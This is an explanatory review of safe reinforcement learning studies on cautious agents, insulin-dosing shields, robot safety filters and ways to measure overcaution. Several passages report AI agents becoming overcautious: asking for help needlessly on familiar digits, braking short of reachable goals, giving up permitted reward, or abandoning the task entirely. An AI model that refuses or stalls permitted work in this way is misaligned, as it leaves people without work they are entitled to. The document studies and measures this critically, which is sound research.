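The Doom agents became too cautious because their early attempts so often ended in harm. An agent can also be cautious because it has no experience of a situation. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025, first posted in 2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues trained an agent to name handwritten digits and then showed it images of clothing and letters. At its most cautious setting, the agent asked for help with 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters, but under 3% of ordinary digits. The researchers never told it which images were unfamiliar or which action was safe.

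The agent's caution comes from disagreement among its many models of the reward. It plans for the least favourable model, much as the Bayesian guardrail uses the most cautious plausible theory. But the true reward could be lower than every model predicts, so the lowest prediction is not a sound bound.

### Eleven actions

For each image, the agent chooses one of 11 actions. Ten of them name a digit, which earns a reward of 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers describe it as asking for help, but the agent identifies actions only by number. The agent trains on 60,000 digits from MNIST, then receives no more rewards and stops learning.

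An ordinary agent predicts the reward of each action with one neural network and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the image shows a boot, this agent asks for help only if all ten digit predictions are below 0.25, so a chance resemblance to a single digit is enough to stop it from asking. It asked for help with only about 2% of the clothing images and 1% of the letters.

### Planning for the worst models

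The cautious agent uses k-of-N optimization, which Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, developed for decisions with uncertain rewards or outcomes. For the digit task, it works as follows:

1. Train 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. All of them learn from the same digits, but each has different random starting weights and receives the images in a different order.
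2. Draw N of the networks and calculate what the current policy would earn according to each.
3. Average the predictions of the k networks that give the policy the lowest reward.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that do better than it does under this average, then return to step 2 with new networks.

The agent goes through steps 2 to 4 a hundred times. If r̄(a) is the averaged prediction for action a and π(b) is the probability that the policy takes action b, step 4 computes

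regret of a = r̄(a) − Σ π(b) r̄(b)

The next policy takes each action with a probability proportional to the positive regret it has built up so far.

Chen and Bowling describe the procedure as a game against an adversary who picks the k worst models out of N. If k equals N, the adversary must pick every model, so the agent maximizes its average reward. When k is 1, a larger N makes the agent more cautious. The adversary's model has a 64% chance of being among the most pessimistic 5% of all models when N is 20, compared with 40% when N is 10. As N grows further, the agent optimizes almost only for the worst case, which Chen and Bowling call overly conservative.

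Suppose three networks predict the rewards for a picture of a boot, and only two of the digits look at all likely.

| Network | "3" | "7" | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

An agent that used either network A alone or the average would answer "3". The 1-of-3 agent asks for help, because under network C every other choice earns less than 0.25. If the picture really showed a 3, all three networks might predict between 0.97 and 1 for "3". The worst case would then be 0.97, so even the most cautious agent would answer "3".

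### Why the networks agree about help

The example works only because the networks agree about help and disagree about the digits. In the first version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2021) explain this by the last layer of each network, which computes

predicted reward of action a = wₐ · h(x) + bₐ

Here h(x) is a list of features that the network extracts from image x, wₐ holds the weights for action a, and bₐ is a fixed offset. For the action of asking for help, a network can fit all its training data with zero weights and an offset of 0.25. Training often favours small weights, so every network tends towards this solution, which also predicts 0.25 for a boot.

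The weights for the digits can't be zero, because those rewards depend on the image. Each network learns its own features, and the training data only force their predictions to match on digits, so their predictions for boots can differ.

A test with less data supports this explanation. The researchers added a little noise to the rewards, so a network needed many examples to learn that asking for help always earns about the same reward. With 600 training images, more cautious settings did not make the agent ask for help more often with clothing and letters, because the networks had not yet learned that help was reliable. With 6,000 images, more cautious settings did make the agent ask more often, and the effect was stronger than with all 60,000.

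Pessimism made the agent with 600 images worse at its original task. On familiar digits, the 1-of-20 setting gave a wrong answer 7.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the 10-of-10 setting, which averages its models. An agent therefore has to know the ordinary situation fairly well before this kind of caution is useful.

### One image at a time or all together

The agent asked for help with 89% of the clothing images when it worked out a policy for each image separately, but with only 29% when it optimized one policy for all of them together.

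| Images | Help requested, separate policies | Help requested, one policy for all |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
| Familiar digits | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The difference arises because the adversary can pick a different worst model for every image when each image has its own policy. When one policy covers all images, the adversary has to pick the models that are worst on average, and a model that is pessimistic about boots may be optimistic about shirts.

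Suppose network A predicts 0.9 for the most likely digit on a boot and 0.1 for the most likely digit on a shirt, while network B predicts the reverse. If the agent evaluates each image separately, naming a digit has a worst case of 0.1, so it asks for help with both. But if it evaluates the two images together, naming a digit for both earns an average of 0.5 under either network, more than the 0.25 it earns by asking for help, so it never asks.

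The separate calculation overstates the danger to the whole set, since no single network predicts a low reward for every image. Adding up the collision risks at 20 checkpoints has the same fault when they all depend on one gust of wind. But the separate calculation led to better behaviour here, because no digit is a correct label for a boot or a shirt. The calculation for the whole set let the agent risk guessing, on the assumption that its mistakes would cancel out.

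The letters that the agent did not ask for help with were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o, s and z. The image tests contain no unfamiliar images that the agent could safely name, such as digits in an unusual style, so they can't show whether it would ask for help too often.

### The cost on familiar digits

The table shows how the 1-of-20 agent treated familiar digits when the researchers changed the reward for help. All the figures are for separate policies.

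| Reward for help | Right | Help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 96.9% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0% |

At 0.25, the agent with the 10-of-10 setting was right on 99.4% of the digits and wrong on 0.6%. Caution therefore replaced about 2.5 percentage points of right answers and 0.3 points of wrong ones with requests for help, so roughly nine in ten of the extra requests were unnecessary. The average reward fell from 0.994 to 0.976, a small loss in exchange for the behaviour on clothing.

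It is less clear whether the requests prevented mistakes. In the repeat experiment with noisy rewards and all 60,000 images, the 1-of-20 agent made slightly more mistakes than the 10-of-10 agent (0.9% against 0.6%). It also made more mistakes when help was worth only 0.1. When the models disagree and help is worth little, a worst-case policy may divide its choices among several digits, which would explain the extra mistakes.

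The reward for asking for help also strongly affects how often the agent asks in unfamiliar situations. With a reward of 0.5, the agent asked for help with almost all the new images, and with a reward of 0.1 it asked less often. Although the researchers didn't have to mark asking for help as the safe action, they did have to choose its reward.

### Safe choices that depend on the situation

A designer could get similar results in this task from a detector that recognises unfamiliar images and always triggers the help action. The researchers therefore removed the help action. The agent now had only the ten digits, numbered a = 0 to 9, with these rewards:

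a + 1, if the digit is right

−(a + 2) / 9, if it is wrong

Calling an image a 0 earns 1 if correct and loses 0.22 if wrong, while calling it a 9 earns 10 or loses 1.22. If all digits are equally common, every blind guess averages −0.1, so guessing a low digit is cautious only because it loses less when wrong. A detector could flag the boot, but the agent would have no safe action to take.

For images of clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower numbers on average than the agents that didn't prepare for the worst. The differences were smaller for letters when one policy covered all of them, but the more cautious agents still chose lower numbers.

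The researchers then restored the option to ask for help and added a signal that showed whether help was available. Asking earned a safe 0.05 when help was available but lost 1.22 when it was not, which made it the worst choice. The cautious agents learned the difference. With new images, they often asked when help was available, and when it was not, they never asked and chose low numbers instead.

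This success had a much higher price on familiar digits, again with separate policies.

| Setting | Right, help available | Help requested | Right, no help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20 | 84.1% | 10.4% | 88.5% |
| 1-of-10 | 90.7% | 3.3% | 92.2% |
| 5-of-10 | 98.8% | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| 10-of-10 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 99.3% |

Without help, the most cautious agent gave a wrong answer for 11.5% of the digits it had trained to recognise, compared with 0.7% for the 10-of-10 agent. A plausible cause is that a wrong answer with a low number seems low-risk as soon as one network out of 20 assigns a low probability to the right one. A correct 9 is worth 10, so giving up such answers loses a lot of reward. The 5-of-10 setting avoided nearly all of this loss, so designers can't assume that the setting that is most cautious on new images is the best one overall.

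### Obstacles on the road

In the last task, the agent drives a car along a two-lane road with a ditch on either side. It can see two spaces ahead but drive up to three spaces per step, which is too fast to avoid every obstacle. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space in a ditch, and loses twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the test.

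The agent had no evidence about what happens when a car hits an obstacle on the road. Some of its networks predicted the same penalty as in a ditch, and others did not. If the penalty applies, a car that hits an obstacle at speed v earns v − 2v = −v; otherwise, it earns v. The pessimistic outcome is −3 at full speed but only −1 at the lowest speed, so an agent that prepares for it has a reason to slow down.

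More cautious settings drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. The least cautious settings almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. This looks like useful caution, because the car became careful about a danger it had never experienced on the road, and no designer had specified that slow driving was safe.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also prove that the method approaches the best possible policy for a chosen k and N in tasks that never end, like this one. With rewards between −U and U, the gap after T rounds is at most

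2U √|A| / ((1 − γ) √T) + 4U √(2 ln(1/p) / T)

with probability 1 − p, where |A| is the number of actions and γ the discount factor. This is itself a very loose bound. With five actions, γ at 0.99, 100 rounds and 95% confidence, it allows a gap of about 46U, although no two policies can differ by more than 2U. It would take about 21 million rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1U. The evidence that 100 rounds are enough comes from the experiments, where the policies stopped improving quickly.

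### A robot that waters plants

The method for the driving task stores a policy for every possible state and evaluates it exactly, which is impossible in large worlds. The image experiments also needed a lot of computation, about 50 hours each on a graphics processor. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) adapted the approach to a simulated robot that waters plants in a room with more than 10²¹ possible states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but it receives this feedback in only one half of the room.

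With a single reward model, the robot learned to water the plants in both halves, so it was often right to apply its experience to places without feedback. The researchers then put cacti in the half without feedback, where watering one gives a reward of −1. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although the cacti looked different.

In another test, the robot received feedback on plants and cacti, then encountered new kinds of plant in the other half of the room. The researchers trained 500 reward models and compared two cautious settings with a single model. The new plants in the table differ only in the three-digit code the robot uses to recognise them. An ordinary plant has the code 110 and a cactus has 011.

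| Plant, in the half without feedback | Waterings per run, single model | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| New, 100 | 4.01 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| New, 111 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| New, 010 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| New, 001 and 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious robots watered the most tempting new plant about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants slightly more than before, so caution had not stopped them from acting. Extreme pessimism added little, because the 5-of-10 setting already had almost the full effect.

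However, the comparison is with a single network rather than the average of several. Mohammedalamen and Bowling note that a well-trained ensemble is often more accurate than a single model, so part of the improvement may not come from pessimism. The result for the single model is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02 waterings. Finally, the cautious robot will neglect the new plants if they need water.

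### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement among an agent's models protects it only if some of them predict the danger. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives this condition for language models, whose training can exploit errors in the reward model that scores their answers. Using the lowest score from several reward models prevents this as long as at least one of them doesn't overestimate the true reward. If they all share the same error, the lowest score is too high as well.

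A few correct models may not be enough. Suppose 1% of the driving agent's networks predict a penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road. A random draw of 20 networks includes at least one of them only 18% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent trains as if the obstacle were harmless.

The networks can also agree without evidence. No version of the robot ever watered the plants coded 001 and 101, probably because the networks all treated them like cacti. The networks also all read an "o" as a 0. More pessimism would not have corrected that reading, which is harmless in a postcode but wrong in a password.

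The networks' agreement about help is the same kind of guess. They all predict that help with a boot will earn 0.25, but all their evidence comes from digits. Theoretical work often assumes a reliable safe option. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026), for example, assumes that an agent can always abstain for a reward of 0, while acting may be arbitrarily harmful. If help becomes slow or harmful in an unfamiliar situation, the digit agent will keep asking for it, much as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

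The experiments with digits, driving and plants also cover only uncertainty about rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues open their paper with a car driving in snow for the first time. Snow makes a car slide, which changes the effects of its actions, but their method assumes that the agent already knows those effects. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) instead train their agent first in varied environments where failure does little harm, such as simulators. The agent uses that experience to estimate risk when it moves to a setting where failure does more harm.

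Finally, an attacker could make the agent too cautious. Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn that somebody might manipulate its uncertainty or hide the features that predict rewards. If an attacker could make ordinary digits look unfamiliar, the agent would ask for help instead of naming them.

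## Insulin controllers tested on patients they were not trained on

The digit agent could ask for help whenever an image looked unfamiliar, but a program that recommends insulin doses can't, because a patient's blood glucose keeps changing whatever the program does. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether insulin controllers that learned to be safe on one simulated patient were also safe on others. On new patients, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range fell by about 10 percentage points for most controllers.

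### Why doing nothing is not safe

Insulin lowers blood glucose and food raises it. The usual target is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin pushes glucose below this range, which is immediately dangerous. Too little lets it rise above, which harms the body over time and can become an emergency.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, while those with type 2 make some but respond to it weakly. In the simulator, patients with an insulin pump receive a steady background dose, and all patients eat scheduled meals. Every five minutes, the controller can recommend an extra dose of insulin, some carbohydrate, both or neither. Recommending neither, the null action, is right much of the time, but it lets glucose climb after a large meal and fall if the background dose is too strong.

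The training reward compares the predicted risk over the next two hours with and without the recommended action. It also adds a small bonus for doing nothing while glucose is in range and subtracts a penalty for doing nothing while glucose is above 180.

To judge the results, Kwon and colleagues average a standard clinical risk score over time. At a glucose level of G, the score is

10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

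The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches about 22 at both 50 and 250, so a fall of 62 counts as much as a rise of 138. A controller can't keep lowering this score by giving less insulin, because the added highs eventually outweigh the lows it prevents.

### One patient in training, nine in the test

The study covers eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which learn under a limit on harm. The researchers trained each algorithm separately for type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one, and for children, adolescents and adults. They trained each controller on one virtual patient, then tested it, without further learning, on nine others from the same group for seven simulated days.

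Patients in the same group can differ a lot. The children weigh between 23.7 and 45.5 kg. In the simplified model behind the reward, the rise in glucose from a meal is inversely proportional to body weight, so the same meal raises glucose almost twice as much in the lightest child as in the heaviest. Patients also differ in how they absorb and respond to insulin, and the controller can't observe these traits directly.

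| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
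| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

A drop of 10 percentage points means another 2.4 hours a day outside the target range. PCPO is the only algorithm without a drop, but it had failed to learn the task during training, so a small gap between training and test performance does not by itself indicate safety.

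These are clinical measures, and a drop in them doesn't prove that a controller broke its formal harm budget. That budget was generous, allowing a total cost of 100 per training day. By the study's cost formula, a patient who stayed at 229 mg/dL all day would incur a cost of only about 99. The controllers did well on their training patients mostly because the reward also favoured good glucose control, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a strict budget would have carried over to new patients.

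The study also doesn't show whether the most conservative algorithms were the safest on new patients, because Kwon and colleagues don't rank the algorithms by caution. Their risk scores do allow a rough comparison of safety in training and on new patients. FOCOPS had the second-lowest risk in training but the fifth-lowest on new patients, while CPO went from fourth-lowest to lowest. RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had the highest risk of the seven working algorithms in both settings. The differences between the seven on new patients are mostly within the variation between training runs, so safety in training was a weak guide to safety on new patients.

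All seven working algorithms caused more low-glucose events than high ones in new patients, for every type of diabetes. This happened even though the simulator blocks extra insulin when the glucose reading is below 70. By then, an earlier dose may already be lowering glucose.

### How the shield works

To reduce these failures, the researchers added a shield at run time. It leaves the controller's training unchanged and works in four steps:

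1. If glucose is below 60, the shield strongly favours 15 g of rescue carbohydrate and discourages any insulin. This step needs no prediction.
2. If glucose is at least 80, the shield takes the insulin doses that the controller considers most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size.
3. A learned model predicts how glucose would develop after each pair.
4. The shield penalizes a pair if the predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is somewhat stricter than the clinical limit of 180.

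The shield also discourages large insulin doses whenever glucose is between 70 and 180. The researchers switched off the predictive check between 60 and 80 because small errors in the readings had made the shield overreact in that range, triggering repeated and unnecessary rescue meals.

A penalty makes an action unlikely without forbidding it. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the controller gives an unsafe dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, a penalty of 5 lowers the unsafe dose's probability to about 5.7%, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to about 0.04%.

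The model adapts to each patient without retraining. It computes several basic glucose curves from the patient's recent history and combines them using the weights that best fit that patient's earlier data.

The lower threshold of 80 is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates glucose by no more than 10 with some probability, any action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability. They set this margin of 10 at about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 on held-out simulated days. In a separate test on unseen data, the average error was 30 for children with type 1 diabetes and 13 for adults with type 1, and it was above 10 in five of the nine patient groups. The margin is therefore probably too small for many of the patients who need it most, and the improvements below come without a meaningful guarantee.

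### What the shield changed

The paper's summary reports gains of 13 to 14% in time in range for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. These are percentage points and apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. The table shows the percentage-point change for every algorithm on new patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
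| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

For type 2 patients with a pump, the shield raised time in range to 95.1% for CPO and 93.0% for PPO-Lagrangian. Both did better than they had on their training patients overall. The shield also lowered CPO's risk score by 2.8, to 2.1, and PPO-Lagrangian's by 2.4, to 2.7. Glucose became steadier, with its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) falling by 6.7 points for CPO and 5.5 for PPO-Lagrangian.

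Without a pump, variability rose by about 4 to 5 points for PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, although their time in range improved. The researchers attribute the rise in variability to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly. A rescue meal is worth some variability if it prevents a dangerous low, but TRPO-Lagrangian's time in range improved by only 0.7 points.

The shield's gains were smaller in a later test in the same paper. Across the three types of diabetes, it added an average of 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lagrangian, compared with 7.8 and 8.9 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The shield still added 5.0 points for PPO-Lagrangian when simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations.

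### The cost of fixed caution

The researchers also tried a simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on safety features in commercial pumps. It forces a rescue meal when glucose is below 70 and blocks extra insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. When glucose is above 250, the shield pushes the controller to give insulin if little insulin from earlier doses is still active. The table compares the two shields on new patients with type 1 diabetes.

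| Controller | Shield | Low events | High events | Time in range | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 12.4% | 0.3% | 81.7% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 1.8% | 7.1% | 82.7% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Predictive | 5.5% | 0.2% | 86.9% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 13.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed rules | 3.5% | 14.2% | 73.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Predictive | 4.0% | 2.4% | 85.8% | 3.9 |

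The fixed rules prevented the most lows but caused so many highs that the overall risk increased. Counting only lows would make them look like the safest choice. For PPO-Lagrangian, the predictive shield prevented almost as many lows with hardly any extra highs, so most of the additional caution in the fixed rules was harmful, even by a purely medical standard. The exception was PCPO, for which the fixed rules sometimes worked better because the predictive shield can only adjust a controller's proposals, and PCPO's were poor.

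The study reports how often the shields intervened, but not how often they did so unnecessarily, meaning that the original action would have kept glucose in range. For the seven working algorithms, the predictive shield was active in 28% to 34% of decisions, compared with 19% to 26% for the fixed rules. A simulator could identify unnecessary interventions by running the original action and the shield's replacement from the same moment. With the predictive shield, the controllers took 33 to 41 times as long to run as they did alone, which may be acceptable when decisions are five minutes apart.

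### A margin that follows recent errors

The diabetes shield adapts its predictions but keeps the same thresholds for everyone. A shield for simulated robots also adapts its margin. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) studied robots that cannot observe their mass, friction, damping, inertia or gravity, all of which change between episodes.

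When the robot is near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then computes

safety score = predicted clearance − 2Γ

The clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the minimum distance that the designers require. Conformal prediction sets Γ, with the aim of covering 98% of the errors in the shield's recent predictions. Suppose an action has a predicted clearance of 10 cm. If Γ is 2 cm, the score is 6 cm and the action passes. If the robot's movements become harder to predict and Γ rises to 6 cm, the score is −2 cm and the action fails. When every sampled action fails, the shield takes the one with the highest score rather than automatically stopping the robot.

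The theory behind the shield limits the long-run share of harmful steps to

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε is the share of steps at which no action passes. With δ at 2% and ε at 10%, the limit is 11.8%. This bound can be very loose, since it counts every step without a passing action as harmful. It also depends on Γ covering the errors as often as intended.

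During training, the researchers multiplied the physical quantities by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. For the off-distribution test, they used factors from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added two hazards in most tasks. They combined the shield with a training method that discourages actions with high long-term costs. In their plots, the combination earned high rewards with few violations in all four kinds of task. CPO and Saute, a method that tracks the remaining harm budget, also had few violations but earned less reward, although they received the true physical factors as input and the new method had to infer them.

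The off-distribution results appear only in plots, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The training results are mixed. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the combination with 10 sampled actions reduced violations from 2.23% of steps to 1.84%, but the reward fell from 15.6 to 13.7. With 50 sampled actions, violations rose to 2.65% and the reward was 13.2, so sampling more actions did not reliably improve the shield.

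### Agents that adapt from their own history

Some newer agents adapt to a task by reading a record of their earlier attempts, while their network's weights stay fixed. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a shield to such an agent, called SCARED. Four networks estimate how much harm will follow each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest estimate. If that estimate Q is above the remaining harm budget B, the shield multiplies the action's weight by

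exp(−(Q − B))

With a remaining budget of 2, an action with an estimated cost of 3 keeps 37% of its weight, and one with a cost of 5 keeps 5%. In practice, the researchers first multiply the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, which offsets some of the pessimism.

They tested the shield over a range of budgets. In the first three tasks below, goals and obstacles moved from the centre of the map to the edges, a real change from training. In the last two, a simulated animal had to run at new target speeds within the training range. The table shows the difference from SCARED alone.

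| Task | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | +54% | −44% |
| Point robot | +36% | −2% |
| Car robot | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

In the three off-distribution tasks, the shield increased reward without increasing average cost. This is possible because a policy can be both wasteful and harmful, and a better estimate of harm can correct both faults. With a budget near 1 in the grid world, for example, SCARED earned a total reward below 10, while the shielded agent earned more than 40 and stayed within the budget. The shielded agent did exceed some budgets close to zero, where even a small estimation error can put it over the limit.

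The shield made HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, too cautious. In a test with budgets spread evenly from 0 to 5, averaging about 2.5, SCARED's average cost was only 1.84 without the shield. The shield cut it to 0.35 and reduced the reward from 253 to 154. Some of the extra caution may have helped at the smallest budgets, but on average the agent gave up reward to avoid harm that its designers had allowed.

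Kwon and colleagues suggest that inaccurate predictions caused this, because the model's error in predicting the next state was largest for HalfCheetah. This explanation is uncertain because they also found that the error affected the estimated cost least in HalfCheetah out of the five tasks, although the scales may not be fully comparable. Another possible cause is that the shield compared only eight actions at a time. Comparing more actions increased both HalfCheetah's reward and its cost.

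### Is an adaptive margin better than a wide one?

A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the least predictable case, and the insulin task leaves little room for a wide margin. If the designers applied their rule of twice the typical error to children with type 1 diabetes, the margin would be about 60 mg/dL at each end. The shield would then accept only predictions that stay above 130 and below 120, so it would reject every prediction. Penalizing every candidate equally would not help the controller choose between them.

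An adaptive margin can stay narrow for predictable patients and robots, but it needs data before it can adjust. The robot shield collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode and applies no conformal margin during that time. The history-based shield at first caused more harm than SCARED alone, and became safer only from the third attempt with the point robot and the second with the car robot. The diabetes shield relies on its fixed rules until it has enough history. These systems therefore provide the least tailored protection at the start of a new situation, when a wide margin would be most useful.

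Adaptation may also contribute less than it seems to. In the diabetes study, fitting the model to each patient reduced its average prediction error by only 1% to 10% compared with using the same weights for everyone with that type of diabetes. Most of the shield's advantage over the fixed rules may come from prediction itself rather than from fitting the model to each patient.

None of the three studies compares an adaptive margin with a fixed wide one in an otherwise identical shield. In the closest comparison, Borquez and Fisac's racing-car test, the variable filter was faster than the strict one but no safer. For insulin, a direct test would run the same predictive shield with several fixed margins and an adaptive one, counting glucose lows and highs separately, starting on the first day with each new patient.

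## How to measure harmful overcaution

Any test that measures only harm, such as a count of low-glucose events, can favour an overcautious system. If doing nothing incurs no penalty, a system that always takes the null action gets a perfect score.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, for example, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulate a planner that steers a ball through a maze with a block in a random place. A filter checks each action and makes the ball brake if the action seems dangerous. The researchers set both filters in the table to miss about 2% of dangerous actions.

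| Filter | Episodes ending in a collision | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 72% |
| Uses the planner's summary of the camera image | 4% | 39% |
| Uses a separate network trained to recognise danger | 7% | 72% |

The filter that ranks best on collisions alone, at 4%, stopped the planner short of the goal in 61% of the episodes where the goal was reachable. It braked far too often because the planner's summary left out the block, so the filter could not tell where the block was.

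Several measures can reveal such losses. In the formulas below, R is an agent's average reward per run and C its average cost.

### Reward at equal cost

The simplest measure compares two agents that cause the same amount of harm:

reward gap = R(B) − R(A), where C(A) = C(B)

Tomilin and colleagues trained two safe variants of PPO at the middle difficulty level of the Doom game Remedy Rush. The two ended with almost the same cost, but their rewards differed by about 28 points. P3O earned a reward of 31.91 at a cost of 4.85, while PPOSauté earned 3.72 at a cost of 4.80.

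The gap doesn't show why an agent does badly. PPOSauté picked up nearly as many harmful items as P3O, so it was probably clumsy rather than overcautious. An agent that gives up has a cost near zero, and there may be no useful agent at that cost to compare it with. If both agents are overcautious, the gap between them may be zero.

### Distance from the best known frontier

A tester can compare an agent with everything else that is known to work on the task. The reward-cost frontier gives the highest reward available at each level of cost:

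F(c) = highest R of any known agent, or mix of agents, with C ≤ c

shortfall of A = F(C(A)) − R(A)

A mix runs one agent in some episodes and another in the rest, so its average reward and cost lie between theirs.

For example, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, test SafeQIL, a method that learns to act safely from human demonstrations without receiving the costs. In the navigation task PointGoal1, SafeQIL earned a reward of 5.27 at a cost of 34.22. SAC, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs, earned 27.47 at a cost of 49.15, and the human demonstrator earned 11.39 at a cost of 0.

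Using SAC in about 70% of episodes and the human in the rest would give the same average cost as SafeQIL and a reward of about 22.6, so SafeQIL's shortfall in reward is at least 17.3. Even mixing SAC with standing still would give a reward of about 19.1 at that cost, if standing still has zero cost.

The frontier is only the best found so far, so adding a better agent can increase every other agent's shortfall even though their behaviour hasn't changed. A large shortfall can also come from clumsiness, as it probably did here, since SafeQIL still caused a lot of harm.

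### Reward above the null policy

To separate giving up from clumsiness, a tester can also run a policy that does nothing and use it as the zero point:

progress = (R(A) − R(null)) / (R(reference) − R(null))

The reference may be a human or the best agent within the budget. A value near 0 means the agent achieves no more than it would by doing nothing, and a negative value means its actions make things worse.

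In Remedy Rush at the middle level, PPOCost had stopped attempting the task. It earned 0.01, so its progress is almost 0 with P3O as the reference. In CarButton1, where a simulated car has to press the right button, the agent VICRL earned −14.12 and the human earned 14.11. If standing still earns nothing, VICRL's progress is −1. Its cost of 34.65 shows that it was acting badly rather than freezing.

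An agent can score slightly above zero and still be far too cautious. The designers also have to decide what counts as doing nothing, which for the vehicle that could not stop was steering away. Doing nothing can cause harm, as with insulin, so the tester must measure the null policy's reward and harm instead of assuming that both are zero.

### A ratio that favours doing nothing

It is tempting to combine safety and reward in one number. Papadopoulos and Vouros compare each agent with SAC and compute

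trade-off ratio = percentage fall in cost / percentage fall in reward

They use it to choose the best algorithm for most tasks, and they tuned the algorithms to improve this trade-off. The table gives results for CarPush2, where a car has to push a box to a goal. ICRL learns limits on behaviour from the demonstrations, and SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations. The ratios for the human and for doing nothing use the same formula, assuming that doing nothing has zero reward and zero cost.

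| Agent | Reward | Cost | Fall in cost | Fall in reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.50 | 245.4 | – | – | – |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 88.0 | 64% | 49% | 1.30 |
| ICRL, better of two settings | 1.15 | 178.8 | 27% | 23% | 1.16 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57.2 | 77% | 141% | 0.54 |
| Human | 7.46 | 0 | 100% | −397% | −0.25 |

ICRL is barely safer than SAC, yet its ratio is more than twice that of SafeQIL, which cut the cost by 77%. SafeQIL's low ratio is partly justified, since it earned less reward than it would have by standing still. But the human earned more reward and incurred less cost than every agent, and still has the worst ratio, because a gain in reward makes the ratio negative.

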